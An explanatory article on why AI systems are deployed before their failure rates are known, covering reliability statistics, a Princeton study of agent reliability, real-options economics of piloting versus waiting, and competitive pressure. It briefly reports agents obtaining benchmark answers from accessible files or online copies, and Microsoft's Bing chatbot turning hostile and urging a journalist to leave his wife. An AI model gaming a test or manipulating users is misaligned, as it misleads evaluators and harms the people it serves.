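# Competitive pressure to deploy AI before its reliability is understood

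## What is unknown when an AI system's reliability is not understood?

Companies often release artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and other companies and public bodies often start using them, before anyone knows how often the systems fail. Competition is a common explanation, since companies may fear that a rival will take the customers or the contract while they spend months testing. Whether that explanation is right, and whether the haste is a mistake, are economic and political questions, but both depend on what it takes to learn how often a system fails.

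Air Canada put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, and one customer asked about reduced fares for people travelling to a family funeral. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, so he bought a full-fare ticket. The airline's actual policy didn't allow such refunds after travel, and it rejected his request. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said because the chatbot was legally separate from the company. The tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay damages. The ruling didn't establish what share of the customers who used the chatbot got wrong answers, which an airline would want to know before deploying one.

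Air Canada was the *adopter*, meaning the firm or public body that uses an AI system in its own operations. The *developer* is the organisation that builds and releases the underlying AI model, and is often a different company. *Deployment* means putting a system into real use, where its failures have consequences. A *pilot* is a limited, reversible trial, run mainly to learn how the system performs. For example, an airline could let a chatbot draft replies for a month while staff read each one before sending it.

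*Capability* is what a system can do at its best or on average, and most benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) measure it. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably the system does its task under real conditions, and how bad its failures are. The *failure rate* is a narrower measure, the share of uses, or of hours or miles of use, in which the system fails in a defined way. A system with a low failure rate is still unreliable if its failures are grave. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations, at a cost of $50,000 per failure, loses its owner an average of $5 per conversation, while one that fails once in 100, at $5 per failure, loses five cents.

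Engineers who work on aircraft, reactors and railway signals use an older and stricter definition of reliability: the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition fits AI agents poorly. Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so people disagree about what counts as a failure. It also receives requests that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed mix of requests to average over. And the software, data and users around it keep changing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under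 those conditions. Sales claims such as "99% reliable" usually include none of these.

### How much testing a failure rate needs

Suppose a team does settle on a definition, tests the chatbot on *n* conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3 when *p* is small, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

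A small pilot gives only weak evidence of reliability. After 300 conversations without a failure, the team can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and an airline that handles 5,000 conversations a day could still have up to 50 wrong answers daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If a staff member needs five minutes to check each trial, that is 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

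An adopter who insists on proof from this test will also reject many systems that are good enough. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. A developer who knows this has a reason to resist the test even when it is not hiding any faults.

The best-known example is self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that such cars are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as above, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years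 to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% of its true value would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the equivalent test for them would take only 3.9 million injury-free miles. Rarer failures take more testing to measure, so testers learn how often minor, frequent failures happen before they learn the same about grave, rare ones.

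All these figures assume independent trials, testers who resemble the eventual users, and a system that stays the same. AI systems strain each assumption.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 30,000 trials consist of 300 questions asked 100 times each, and the chatbot handles every repetition of a question alike, the team has learned about only 300 things, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Failures in real use also cluster. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 on which test cars from four companies, including Waymo, dropped out of self-driving mode on Californian roads. Under the assumption of independence, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling (a monthly slope of −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011). But the events varied about twice as much as independence predicts. Allowing for that raised the standard error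 to 0.016, and the improvement could no longer be distinguished from chance. Clustering also weakens a popular remedy, which is to have a second AI check the first. Two AIs that each fail once in 100 uses would both fail once in 10,000 only if their failures were independent, and Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

The mismatch between testers and users can do even more damage, because the test data doesn't reveal it. Suppose that testers write clear, single questions, and the chatbot fails on one in 100,000 of them. Suppose also that 5% of real customers write in ways the testers never tried, perhaps by putting two questions in one message, and the chatbot fails on one in 100 of these messages. The real failure rate is then about 1 in 2,000. Yet the chatbot would have about a three in four chance of answering 30,000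 of the testers' questions without a failure, and the team would then report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

Many adopters rent access to a model that the vendor updates on its own schedule. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about one configuration may no longer be valid once the model, the instructions, the connected tools or the workflow changes, and that the affected parts need testing again. An adopter that has just paid for 30,000 trials may therefore have to pay to repeat some of them. Until it does, it may no longer know the system's failure rate, even if it changed nothing itself.

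### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure what a success rate leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks with a simulated customer and issues refunds or changes bookings under a written policy. The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They then reworded the instructions, injected faults into the agent's tools, and changed the format of the data it received. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they had another AI model check the transcripts for broken rules.

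From this they computed twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency** has four: whether repeated runs end in the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** has three, for tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability** covers calibration (whether tasks rated 80% confident succeed about 80% of the time), discrimination (whether confidence is higher on the tasks that succeed) and the Brier score, which penalises errors of both kinds.
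- **Safety** covers how often the agent broke a rule and how bad the breaches were.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately, so that averaging cannot hide a rare disaster.

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent reliably succeeds or reliably fails when it repeats a task. If an agent handles the same refund request in five identical runs, correctly approving it three times and wrongly refusing it twice, its success rate on that task is 0.6. The consistency score for a task is (2 × success rate − 1)², which here gives 0.04. Five successes out of five would score 1, and so would five failures. Two agents can each succeed 60% of the time over ten tasks and still have very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same six tasks and always fails on the other four scores 1, and its owner can hand those four to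 staff. An agent that succeeds three times in five on every task scores 0.04, and its owner has no particular set of failing tasks to hand over. Both agents would get the same result on a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

The group posts its results online in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give customer-service scores for the two OpenAI models. The *Agent* page gives GAIA scores for GPT-5.5, and the *Provider* page covers Google's Gemini models.

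| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.79 |

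With five runs per task, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency score of 0.60 on GAIA implies that between 42% and 63% of the questions got a mixture of right and wrong answers under identical conditions. A high consistency score does not mean that an agent is accurate. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly but tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, because it repeatedly failed the same questions.

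The researchers' main claim is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The direction is right, but the contrast is partly an effect of how reliability is scored. A third of the overall score is robustness, where most models already score above 0.9 and have little room to improve, and a point on such an index is not comparable with a point of accuracy. The separate metrics are better evidence. Discrimination is the most informative for an adopter, since a common plan is to let the agent handle the cases it is sure of and pass the rest to staff. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate of the 15 models on average, scored 0.52 for discrimination on τ-bench, where 0.5 is chance, so the plan would hardly work with that agent.

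The study also shows how easily measurements of failure can go wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including some wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% accuracy on the full set and 71.8% on the clean one. On GAIA, the team found that agents could get the correct answers, in one case from a file in a folder they had access to and in others from copies of the benchmark online, and it closed these routes. Outside readers then found that the formula for outcome consistency wrongly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The team corrected the formula for the final version, so the range of 30% to 75% that circulated with the preprint no longer holds.

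A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, raised other objections to the design. The overall score weights its parts equally, although a bank would care far more about rule-breaking than about uneven running costs, and the owner of an AI research assistant might not. Rabanser and colleagues answer that adopters can choose their own weights, which is true, but the published ranking still depends on the default. The reviewer also doubted the confidence ratings, since a model's report of its own confidence can shift with the wording of the question. The researchers reply that customers who use these models through the standard interfaces have no better signal. That is a good answer for adopters, but it leaves open what the developers could measure from the inside. The reviewer added that the AI judge of harm itself needs checking, and that neither benchmark represents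 medicine, law or finance.

The study is also small. It ran 26 tasks five times each, for a total of 130 conversations. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on τ-bench would leave a failure rate of up to 2.3% possible, and repeated runs of the same task are hardly independent. The study shows what kinds of failures occur, but it is too small to show that they are as rare as an airline or a hospital would want.

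Perhaps reliability will stop mattering as a separate quantity once accuracy is high enough, because a system that is always right is also consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan take this objection seriously in *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the work. They think unattended, high-stakes use requires accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubted that agents built on language models were on course to reach it. They concede that extending a linear trend through their results would give perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each further cut in the error to be as hard as the one before. The published scores cannot settle the question for current systems, because the tracker's newest entries in late November 2026 were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers had since released stronger models. Adopters choosing among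 the newer models had no scores on this scale to compare, which is an ordinary example of deployment preceding measurement.

### Three kinds of ignorance

When people say that nobody understands a system's reliability, they may mean one of three problems, which have different remedies: nobody has measured it, the vendor has measured it but the buyer has not, or no feasible test could measure it.

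An AI system's failure rate may be unknown only because nobody has spent the money and time to measure it. In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to advise businesses, and it regularly gave illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues report that ten journalists asked it the same question and got different wrong answers. They argue that their metrics would have exposed this and other well-known failures before release. That is easy to claim in hindsight, but this test only requires asking one question ten times and checking the replies. This kind of ignorance is a choice, and deadlines make it worse because testing is the part of the schedule that an organisation can cut without anyone noticing at the launch.

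A vendor can know a failure rate that its customers do not, because it sees more conversations than any one of them. If a vendor has 1,000 customers who have each run 300 conversations, and 30 of those 300,000 conversations failed, the vendor can put the rate at about 1 in 10,000. At least 970 of the customers would have seen no failure, and each of them could rule out only rates above 1%. These customers would learn little by waiting, so they need the vendor to disclose what it knows or an outside evaluator to find out. The vendor's count is also incomplete, because it includes only failures that somebody notices and reports. Air Canada's customer, for example, learned of the chatbot's mistake only when the airline refused his refund. Incident reports count failures but not uses. Pan and colleagues decline to compute rates from such reports, and they call for public registries that would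 record how many systems are in use and for how many hours or tasks.

Some failure rates become known only through wide use. The failure may be too rare for any practical test to measure. Fatal crashes are an example, and self-driving car companies have built up long safety records largely by carrying passengers. Or the failure may depend on behaviour that testers did not think of. Soon after Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the public in 2023, users who had long conversations with it found that it invented sources, turned hostile and, in one published exchange, urged a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Testers could have held long conversations too, so more testing could have removed part of this ignorance, but a large public finds unusual uses faster than any test team. An organisation that delays deployment learns such a rate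 only if others deploy and report what happens. Its own pilot will be slow to reveal the failure. At 300 conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations takes about eleven months, on average, to appear for the first time.

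## When is it worth waiting to learn how often a system fails?

An eleven-month pilot costs an organisation whatever the system would have saved or earned in that time. The pilot can be worth that cost only if its result could change what the organisation does. An airline gains nothing from piloting a chatbot it would launch whatever the result, but if it would cancel the launch after a bad result, the pilot may save it the whole cost of a failed system.

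Economists analyse such choices as *real options*. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share later at an agreed price. The owner buys if the share rises and lets the option lapse if it falls. *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management* (Trigeorgis and Reuer, 2017) applies the same definition to real assets such as factories and products, in which a firm may invest later but does not have to. The standard references are *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) and *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994). In the basic theory, no rival can take the firm's opportunity. Waiting then has value if the firm cannot recover its costs after a failure, does not know whether the project will succeed, and will know more later.

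### A worked example

Suppose an airline must spend $100,000 to put a chatbot into service, and can't recover any of it if it withdraws the chatbot. There is a 60% chance that the chatbot proves reliable, in which case all its future savings have a present value of $240,000. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The airline discounts at 10% a year, so it treats $110,000 next year as equal to $100,000 today.

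| Choice | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.6 × 240 − 100 | 44 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer for free, deploy only if reliable | 0.6 × (240 − 100) ÷ 1.1 | 76.4 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 44 ÷ 1.1 | 40 |
| Run a one-year pilot that costs 10 and reveals the answer | 76.4 − 10 | 66.4 |

Business schools commonly teach firms to invest whenever a project's net present value (its expected benefits minus its cost, in today's money) is above zero. Deploying now passes that test, with a value of 44. But the test compares deploying now with never deploying, and the airline could also deploy next year. If it will know by then how often the system fails, waiting is worth 32.4 more than deploying now. The airline gains 36.4 by avoiding a 40% chance of wasting 100, and loses 4 because its expected profit arrives a year later. If it learns nothing during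 the year, it only loses the 4. An organisation that postpones a launch without testing anything or expecting news from elsewhere likewise loses from the delay and gains nothing.

The airline should pay up to 32.4 for a trial that shows within the year how often the system fails. If the trial costs more than that, deploying immediately is better.

The probability of 0.6 is a guess, and an organisation that does not know a system's failure rate may have little basis for one. But the choice is not very sensitive to it. If the pilot costs 10, piloting is the best choice for any probability between about 8% and 80%. By the usual rule, the airline should deploy as soon as it thinks the chatbot has a 42% chance of being reliable. If it can learn the answer for free by waiting, it should deploy now only if it thinks that chance is above 89%.

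More important, a real pilot doesn't reveal the answer with certainty, and one too small to catch the failures that matter can be worse than none. Suppose a reliable chatbot practically never fails, an unreliable one fails in one conversation in 1,000, and the airline cancels the launch if it sees any failure. An unreliable chatbot would get through a pilot of 300 conversations without a failure 74% of the time. The pilot would then be worth only 39.4, so the airline would do better to skip it and deploy. With 1,000 conversations, the unreliable chatbot would get through 37% of the time, and the pilot would be worth 53 if it still cost 10.

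Waiting is better even if the airline is not averse to risk. An insurer that charged a fair price could turn the gamble between gaining 140 and losing 100 into a certain gain of 44, which is still less than the 76.4 from waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) makes the same point with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. Building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386. If the owner removes the risk by selling widgets in advance on a futures market, building now is still worth $300. Waiting is better because it lets the owner avoid building a factory that would be worth less than it cost.

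### How much more than its cost a project must be worth

In the example, all the uncertainty ends after a year, but the value of many projects keeps changing as wages, prices and customers' tastes change. McDonald and Siegel therefore let the project's value, *V*, drift and fluctuate at random, with percentage changes that follow a normal distribution over each short interval. The firm can pay a fixed cost, *I*, at any time to receive *V*.

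Suppose the firm decides to invest when *V* first reaches some target, *V\**. It will then gain *V\** − *I*, but it has to wait for this gain and so must discount it. The average discount works out to (*V*/*V\**)ᵇ, where *b* is a number above 1. The plan is therefore worth (*V\** − *I*) × (*V*/*V\**)ᵇ today. A higher target brings a bigger gain, but later. Setting the derivative with respect to *V\** to zero gives the best target:

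*V\** = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1)

The number *b* comes from a quadratic equation:

*b* = ½ − (*r* − *y*)/σ² + √{[(*r* − *y*)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²}

Here *r* is the discount rate. The payout rate, *y*, is the share of the project's value that the firm gives up each year by not operating it. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value.

Pindyck sets both rates at 4% and the volatility at 20%. The second term is then zero, *b* is ½ + √2.25 = 2, and the project must be worth at least twice its cost before the firm invests. If a project is worth exactly its cost, the firm gains nothing by investing today, but the right to invest later is worth a quarter of the cost.

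The factor of two, the best-known result of this theory, doesn't apply to most AI projects. A payout rate of 4% suits an apartment building, which returns its value slowly in rent. If an AI system saves money, it tends to do so quickly, and it may be obsolete within a few years. With a payout rate of 50% and a volatility of 40%, the same formula gives a threshold of only 1.17 times the cost. An earlier version of the article, McDonald and Siegel (1982), includes a similar case, in which a firm expects a project to lose a quarter of its value over the next year. The firm may still be right to wait for a premium, but only one of up to about 20%. The threshold is also lower when a rival might take the opportunity.

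The formula also assumes that news about the project arrives whether or not the firm does anything. That is true of wages and prices, but not of a failure rate, which somebody has to measure. The worked example, where the firm has to run a pilot to get the information, is closer to the reliability problem. The formula is more useful for the other reason firms give for waiting, which is that better AI will be on sale next year.

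### Deploying, piloting or waiting while AI improves

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models that second reason. Gaurav Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm specialising in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments whose value the subject could affect.

His model has two dates. The best AI on the market has quality *m₀* at the first date and *M* at the second. The firm cannot predict *M* exactly but expects it to average μ, which is higher than *m₀*. Quality covers everything that makes AI more useful to the firm, including price and reliability. In each period of use the firm earns *A* × *k* × *m*, where *A* is the importance of the task, *k* is the firm's skill at using AI, and *m* is the quality of the AI it runs. Deployment costs *I*, which the firm cannot recover. The discount factor for the second date is δ.

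| Choice at the first date | Value today |
|---|---|
| Deploy | *A* *k₀* *m₀* − *I* + δ *A* (*k₀* + *d*) [*m₀* + ρ(μ − *m₀*)] |
| Wait, then decide | δ × average of max(*A* *k₀* *M* − *I*, 0) |
| Pilot, then decide | −*c* + δ × average of max(*A* (*k₀* + ℓ) *M* − *I*, 0) |

A firm that deploys earns money at once and gains skill *d* from running the system. But it has built its software around today's AI, so it captures only a fraction, ρ, of the later improvement. A firm that waits sees how good the AI has become and deploys only if doing so is profitable, which is why the formula has a "max". A pilot costs *c* and earns nothing, but it raises the firm's skill by ℓ before the firm makes the same decision.

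Tewari illustrates the model with invented numbers: *A* = 1, *k₀* = 0.8, *I* = 2, δ = 0.95, *m₀* = 1, *d* = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and *c* = 0.12. With these values, a firm that waits will deploy later only if the quality of AI exceeds 2.5. Running a pilot raises a firm's skill from 0.8 to 1.2, which lowers that threshold to 1.67.

Suppose the firm's software captures a fifth of any improvement. If the firm expects quality to reach 1.8 on average, deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and piloting 0.117. If it expects 2.4, these values rise to 0.016, 0.160 and 0.726. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but also strengthens the case against deploying today's version, because a firm that deploys early gets only a fifth of the extra quality, while one that decides later gets all of it if it deploys. In general, a small improvement in future AI favours waiting over deploying if the product of *k₀*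 and the probability that the firm will later deploy is greater than ρ(*k₀* + *d*).

Modular design can make deploying worth more than running a pilot. It keeps the firm's data, instructions and checks separate from the AI model, so the firm can replace the model without rebuilding the rest. If the software captures 80% of the improvement instead of 20%, deploying is worth 0.358 when expected quality is 1.8, which is more than the pilot is worth. Tewari derives the share of the improvement, ρ, that the software must capture for deploying to become the best choice. With his numbers, that share is 66% when the firm expects quality to reach 1.4, 48% at 1.8 and 73% at 2.4, because moderate progress helps the modular deployer but rapid progress helps the pilot more.

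When the quality of future AI becomes more uncertain but its expected quality stays the same, waiting and piloting become more valuable, while the value of deploying doesn't change. This is because a firm that can still decline to deploy avoids the losses if AI disappoints and gets the full benefit if it is excellent. Tewari concludes that a firm should often start a pilot early and commit late, but only if the pilot teaches something that will still apply after a change of model. A polished demonstration built around one vendor's current product teaches almost nothing of that kind.

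The model's omissions are a better reason for caution than Tewari's commercial interest, since the algebra is easy to check. In the model, a pilot increases the firm's skill by a known amount but doesn't reveal whether the system is reliable. The firm learns the new AI's quality, including its reliability, for free at the second date. Tewari acknowledges that a real pilot would also provide evidence about whether the use is viable, and adding this would strengthen the case for pilots. The model also treats modular design as free, although each change of AI model may require the new round of tests that Pan and colleagues call for.

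The model's timing also leads it to undervalue waiting and piloting. A firm that deploys at the first date pays *I* and uses the system for two periods, while a firm that waits pays the same *I* for one period of use. In reality, the later deployer would also have years of use ahead of it. Tewari allows for a fixed cost of arriving late, but no competitor in the model reacts to what the firm does. Including such a competitor could make early deployment more attractive, or less attractive if the firm could learn from the competitor's mistakes.

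### Costs that the adopter can recover

The case for waiting weakens if the adopter can undo its decision. McDonald and Siegel state that waiting would have no value in the extreme case where a firm could always recover its investment. Much AI is software that firms rent by the month, so this is a serious objection to applying the theory to AI at all.

In the worked example, suppose the airline deploys the chatbot now, finds after a year that it is unreliable, withdraws it and recovers part of the 100. Each 10 that the airline can recover adds 3.6 to the value of deploying now. If it can recover more than about 89, deploying now is worth more than waiting, even if waiting would let the airline learn the chatbot's reliability for free. The airline should then launch, watch closely and withdraw the chatbot if necessary.

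Cancelling a subscription may be cheap, but the subscription is often a small part of the cost. The adopter also pays to connect the system to its records, rewrite its procedures and train its staff, and it cannot resell any of this. If it has dismissed experienced employees and then drops the system, it has to find and train replacements. Some failures also have effects that dropping the system cannot reverse. For example, businesses that followed illegal advice from New York City's chatbot could not undo their actions by learning later that the advice was wrong.

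McDonald and Siegel open with the example of a government considering whether to build a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. The government can reverse a decision to defer the canal, but it cannot restore the wetland once the canal is built. So the canal's benefits should exceed its costs, including the lost recreation, by some margin before construction starts. For each use of an AI system, the same question is whether switching the system off would restore what a failure damaged. It would not undo a wrongful arrest or a fatal crash, whereas an error in a draft that an employee reads before sending does little lasting harm.

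### Knowledge that comes only from use

Waiting also loses its advantage if nobody can learn the failure rate without deploying the system. In the worked example, waiting without learning is worth 40 and deploying now is worth 44. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) finds that if regulators learn about harms only from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better, because it reveals the harms sooner and lets regulators respond. Gans adds that the case for speed is stronger when society can reverse the adoption.

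This argument depends largely on whether the decision to deploy can be reversed. If the airline has spent its 100 and cannot recover any of it, discovering that the chatbot is unreliable comes too late to help the airline itself. The discovery is useful only if the airline can withdraw the chatbot, recover some of the cost or prevent further harm. So the argument is strong for a customer-service chatbot, where a bad first month costs some refunds, but weak for a system whose first serious failure is the disaster that the test was meant to detect.

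Most systems lie between the extremes, since organisations learn something from tests and something more from use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm chooses how widely to use a technology, and it can never reduce the scale afterwards. The firm learns more as the scale grows and also as time passes. Expanding to learn risks an irreversible mistake, while waiting to learn delays the benefits. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other, because a side effect may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for some time. Neither a large, brief trial nor a small, long one would find it. For example, a support chatbot might slowly erode the ability of the staff who work with it to spot errors.

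A plan that relies on a single pilot may miss problems that appear slowly or only at a larger scale. Expanding in stages, each long enough for slow effects to appear, is more likely to find them. It also takes longer, and at each stage the adopter has to judge whether learning more is worth another delay.

### Harm to people outside the organisation

So far the airline has counted only its own gains and losses. Suppose it can recover 95 of its 100 if it withdraws the chatbot after a year. Deploying now is then worth 78.5 to the airline, slightly more than the 76.4 from waiting. Suppose also that an unreliable chatbot would cost customers 50 during that year, none of which the airline would have to repay. With a 40% chance of this, the expected harm is 20. Deploying now is worth only 58.5 to the airline and its customers together, so the airline would launch even though waiting would be better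 overall.

An adopter may also wait too long because it ignores benefits to others. A hospital that counts only its own revenue, for example, may be too slow to introduce a tool that would mostly benefit its patients. The theory therefore implies that private decisions can be wrong even when the organisation calculates its own interest perfectly, but not that they are generally too hasty.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study uncounted harm across a whole economy, asking how quickly a society should adopt a powerful technology while still learning about the risks of misuse. In their model, the best path is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because it can also do more damage. Tewari reaches a similar conclusion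 for a different reason, because in his model early deployment would lock a firm into inferior software.

Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the firm has learned or how far the firm's interests depart from society's. They propose a limit on how much the firm may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns more, and prove that such a limit gives society the best worst-case result. The firm can still expand more slowly than the limit allows. They assume that the firm either feels the harm less than society does or gains more than its share of the benefits, so any information that makes it hold back would also give society a good reason to want it to. The proof also depends on nobody being able to reduce the scale of the technology afterwards, so it applies better to systems with lasting effects than to software that adopters can easily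 switch off.

### Whether organisations stop when they should

In the worked example, the pilot is worth 66.4 because the airline cancels the launch if the chatbot proves unreliable. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who study business strategy, doubt that organisations are so disciplined. In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), they argue that splitting an investment into stages doesn't make it an option. The benefit comes from abandoning bad projects, and a firm that always continues to the next stage has only spread out its payments.

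The owner of a financial option can wait and watch the share price, which the owner doesn't influence and everyone can observe, until the option expires on a known date. A firm that develops a new product has to act to learn more, because the results depend on its own efforts. If the product disappoints, the team can propose a different design, another group of customers or six more months. A trial can show that a product works but not that it never will, which Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure".

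Differences between executives and project managers make projects harder to stop. An executive with twenty projects can drop one without much regret, but that project's manager may lose a career opportunity, and usually knows more about the project than the executive does. At one technology company, managers told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally decided to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

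In the worked example, if the airline pays for the pilot and then deploys the chatbot whatever happens, the pilot is worth only 30, against 44 for deploying at once. The pilot is the better choice only if the airline cancels at least 38% of the launches that would fail. A pilot of 1,000 conversations would detect the unreliable chatbot 63% of the time. If managers then cancelled the launch in only half of those cases, the airline would stop 32% of the launches that would fail, and it would have done better without a pilot.

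AI projects seem especially prone to this problem. When a chatbot fails its pilot, its supporters can say that the next model will fix the fault, and they may be right. Adner and Levinthal recommend that firms set the scope, deadline and exit conditions before the project starts. An airline might decide in advance to cancel the launch if the chatbot gives more than two wrong answers about refunds in 3,000 test conversations by the end of March. But such a rule could lead the airline to abandon a chatbot that the next model would have made reliable, or one that turned out to be good at a job nobody had planned.

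McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that this makes abandonment too central, because a firm can also gain value by changing a project's scale or redirecting it to another use. They add that exit conditions written at the start reflect only what the firm knew then, so a firm that learns should be free to revise them. This is a fair objection to the definition, since an airline that moves a disappointing chatbot from answering customers to drafting replies for staff has used real flexibility. But the practical problem remains, because a team that can always redefine its project never has to cancel it. Adner and Levinthal answered in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as a mere problem of implementation.

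One compromise is to let the team redirect the project but require a new decision, with a new budget and new exit conditions, each time. For the failed chatbot, a better model would then be a reason to consider a second pilot, which the airline would have to judge as it did the first, by its cost and its chance of changing the decision.

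## How does competition change the value of waiting?

In the worked example, the airline could wait a year without losing its opportunity. When it has competitors, a rival may take that opportunity in the meantime, which makes waiting less attractive. The airline has more reason to hurry if waiting could also lose it existing customers than if it would only miss a new gain.

### A rival who may take the opportunity

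For the airline, deploying the chatbot now is worth 44, and waiting a year to learn for free whether it is reliable is worth 76.4. But a rival could take the whole opportunity during that year, leaving the airline no better or worse off than before. Waiting is still better unless the chance of that is above 42%. If the airline can learn whether the chatbot is reliable only by running the pilot, which costs 10, that threshold drops to 29%.

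Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, shows that a firm whose rival could end the contest at any moment should add the rival's rate of success, λ, to its own discount rate. This changes only the last term in the formula for *b*, which becomes 2(*r* + λ)/σ². With discount and payout rates of 4%, a volatility of 20% and a λ of 20% a year, *b* rises from 2 to 4, so the firm should invest when the project is worth 1.33 times its cost instead of twice. For the software-like project with a payout rate of 50% and a volatility of 40%, the same rival lowers the threshold only from 1.17 to 1.16, because waiting already meant forgoing a large payout.

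However strong the threat, *b*/(*b* − 1) stays above 1, so the firm should invest only if the project is worth more than it costs. Fear of missing an opportunity therefore can't justify a project on which the firm expects to lose money. If the airline thinks the chatbot has only a 40% chance of being reliable, deploying now loses 4 on average, while staying out loses nothing, even if the rival is certain to take the market.

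This approach treats the rival's arrival as a random event. Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010) object in *Strategic investment under uncertainty* that the approach doesn't explain why the rival moves when it does. The rival usually faces the same decision, and its choice depends on what it expects the first firm to do.

### Two firms with the same choice

Suppose two identical airlines must each decide whether to deploy a chatbot now or wait, without seeing the other's decision. A reliable chatbot is worth 240 to an airline that deploys it alone. If both deploy, competition passes much of the saving on to passengers, and it is worth only 115 to each. An airline that waits while its rival deploys a reliable chatbot loses existing business worth 70, and a later launch would not repay its cost. As before, both airlines will know in a year whether the chatbot is reliable, whatever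 they do now. The table gives the expected payoff to one airline.

| | Rival deploys now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy now** | 0.6 × 115 − 100 = −31 | 0.6 × 240 − 100 = 44 |
| **Wait a year** | −0.6 × 70 ÷ 1.1 = −38.2 | 0.6 × (115 − 100) ÷ 1.1 = 8.2 |

Each airline does better by deploying, whatever its rival does, so both deploy and each loses 31 on average. If both had waited, each would have gained 8.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Each airline launches a project that it expects to lose money on, because it expects to lose more by staying out.

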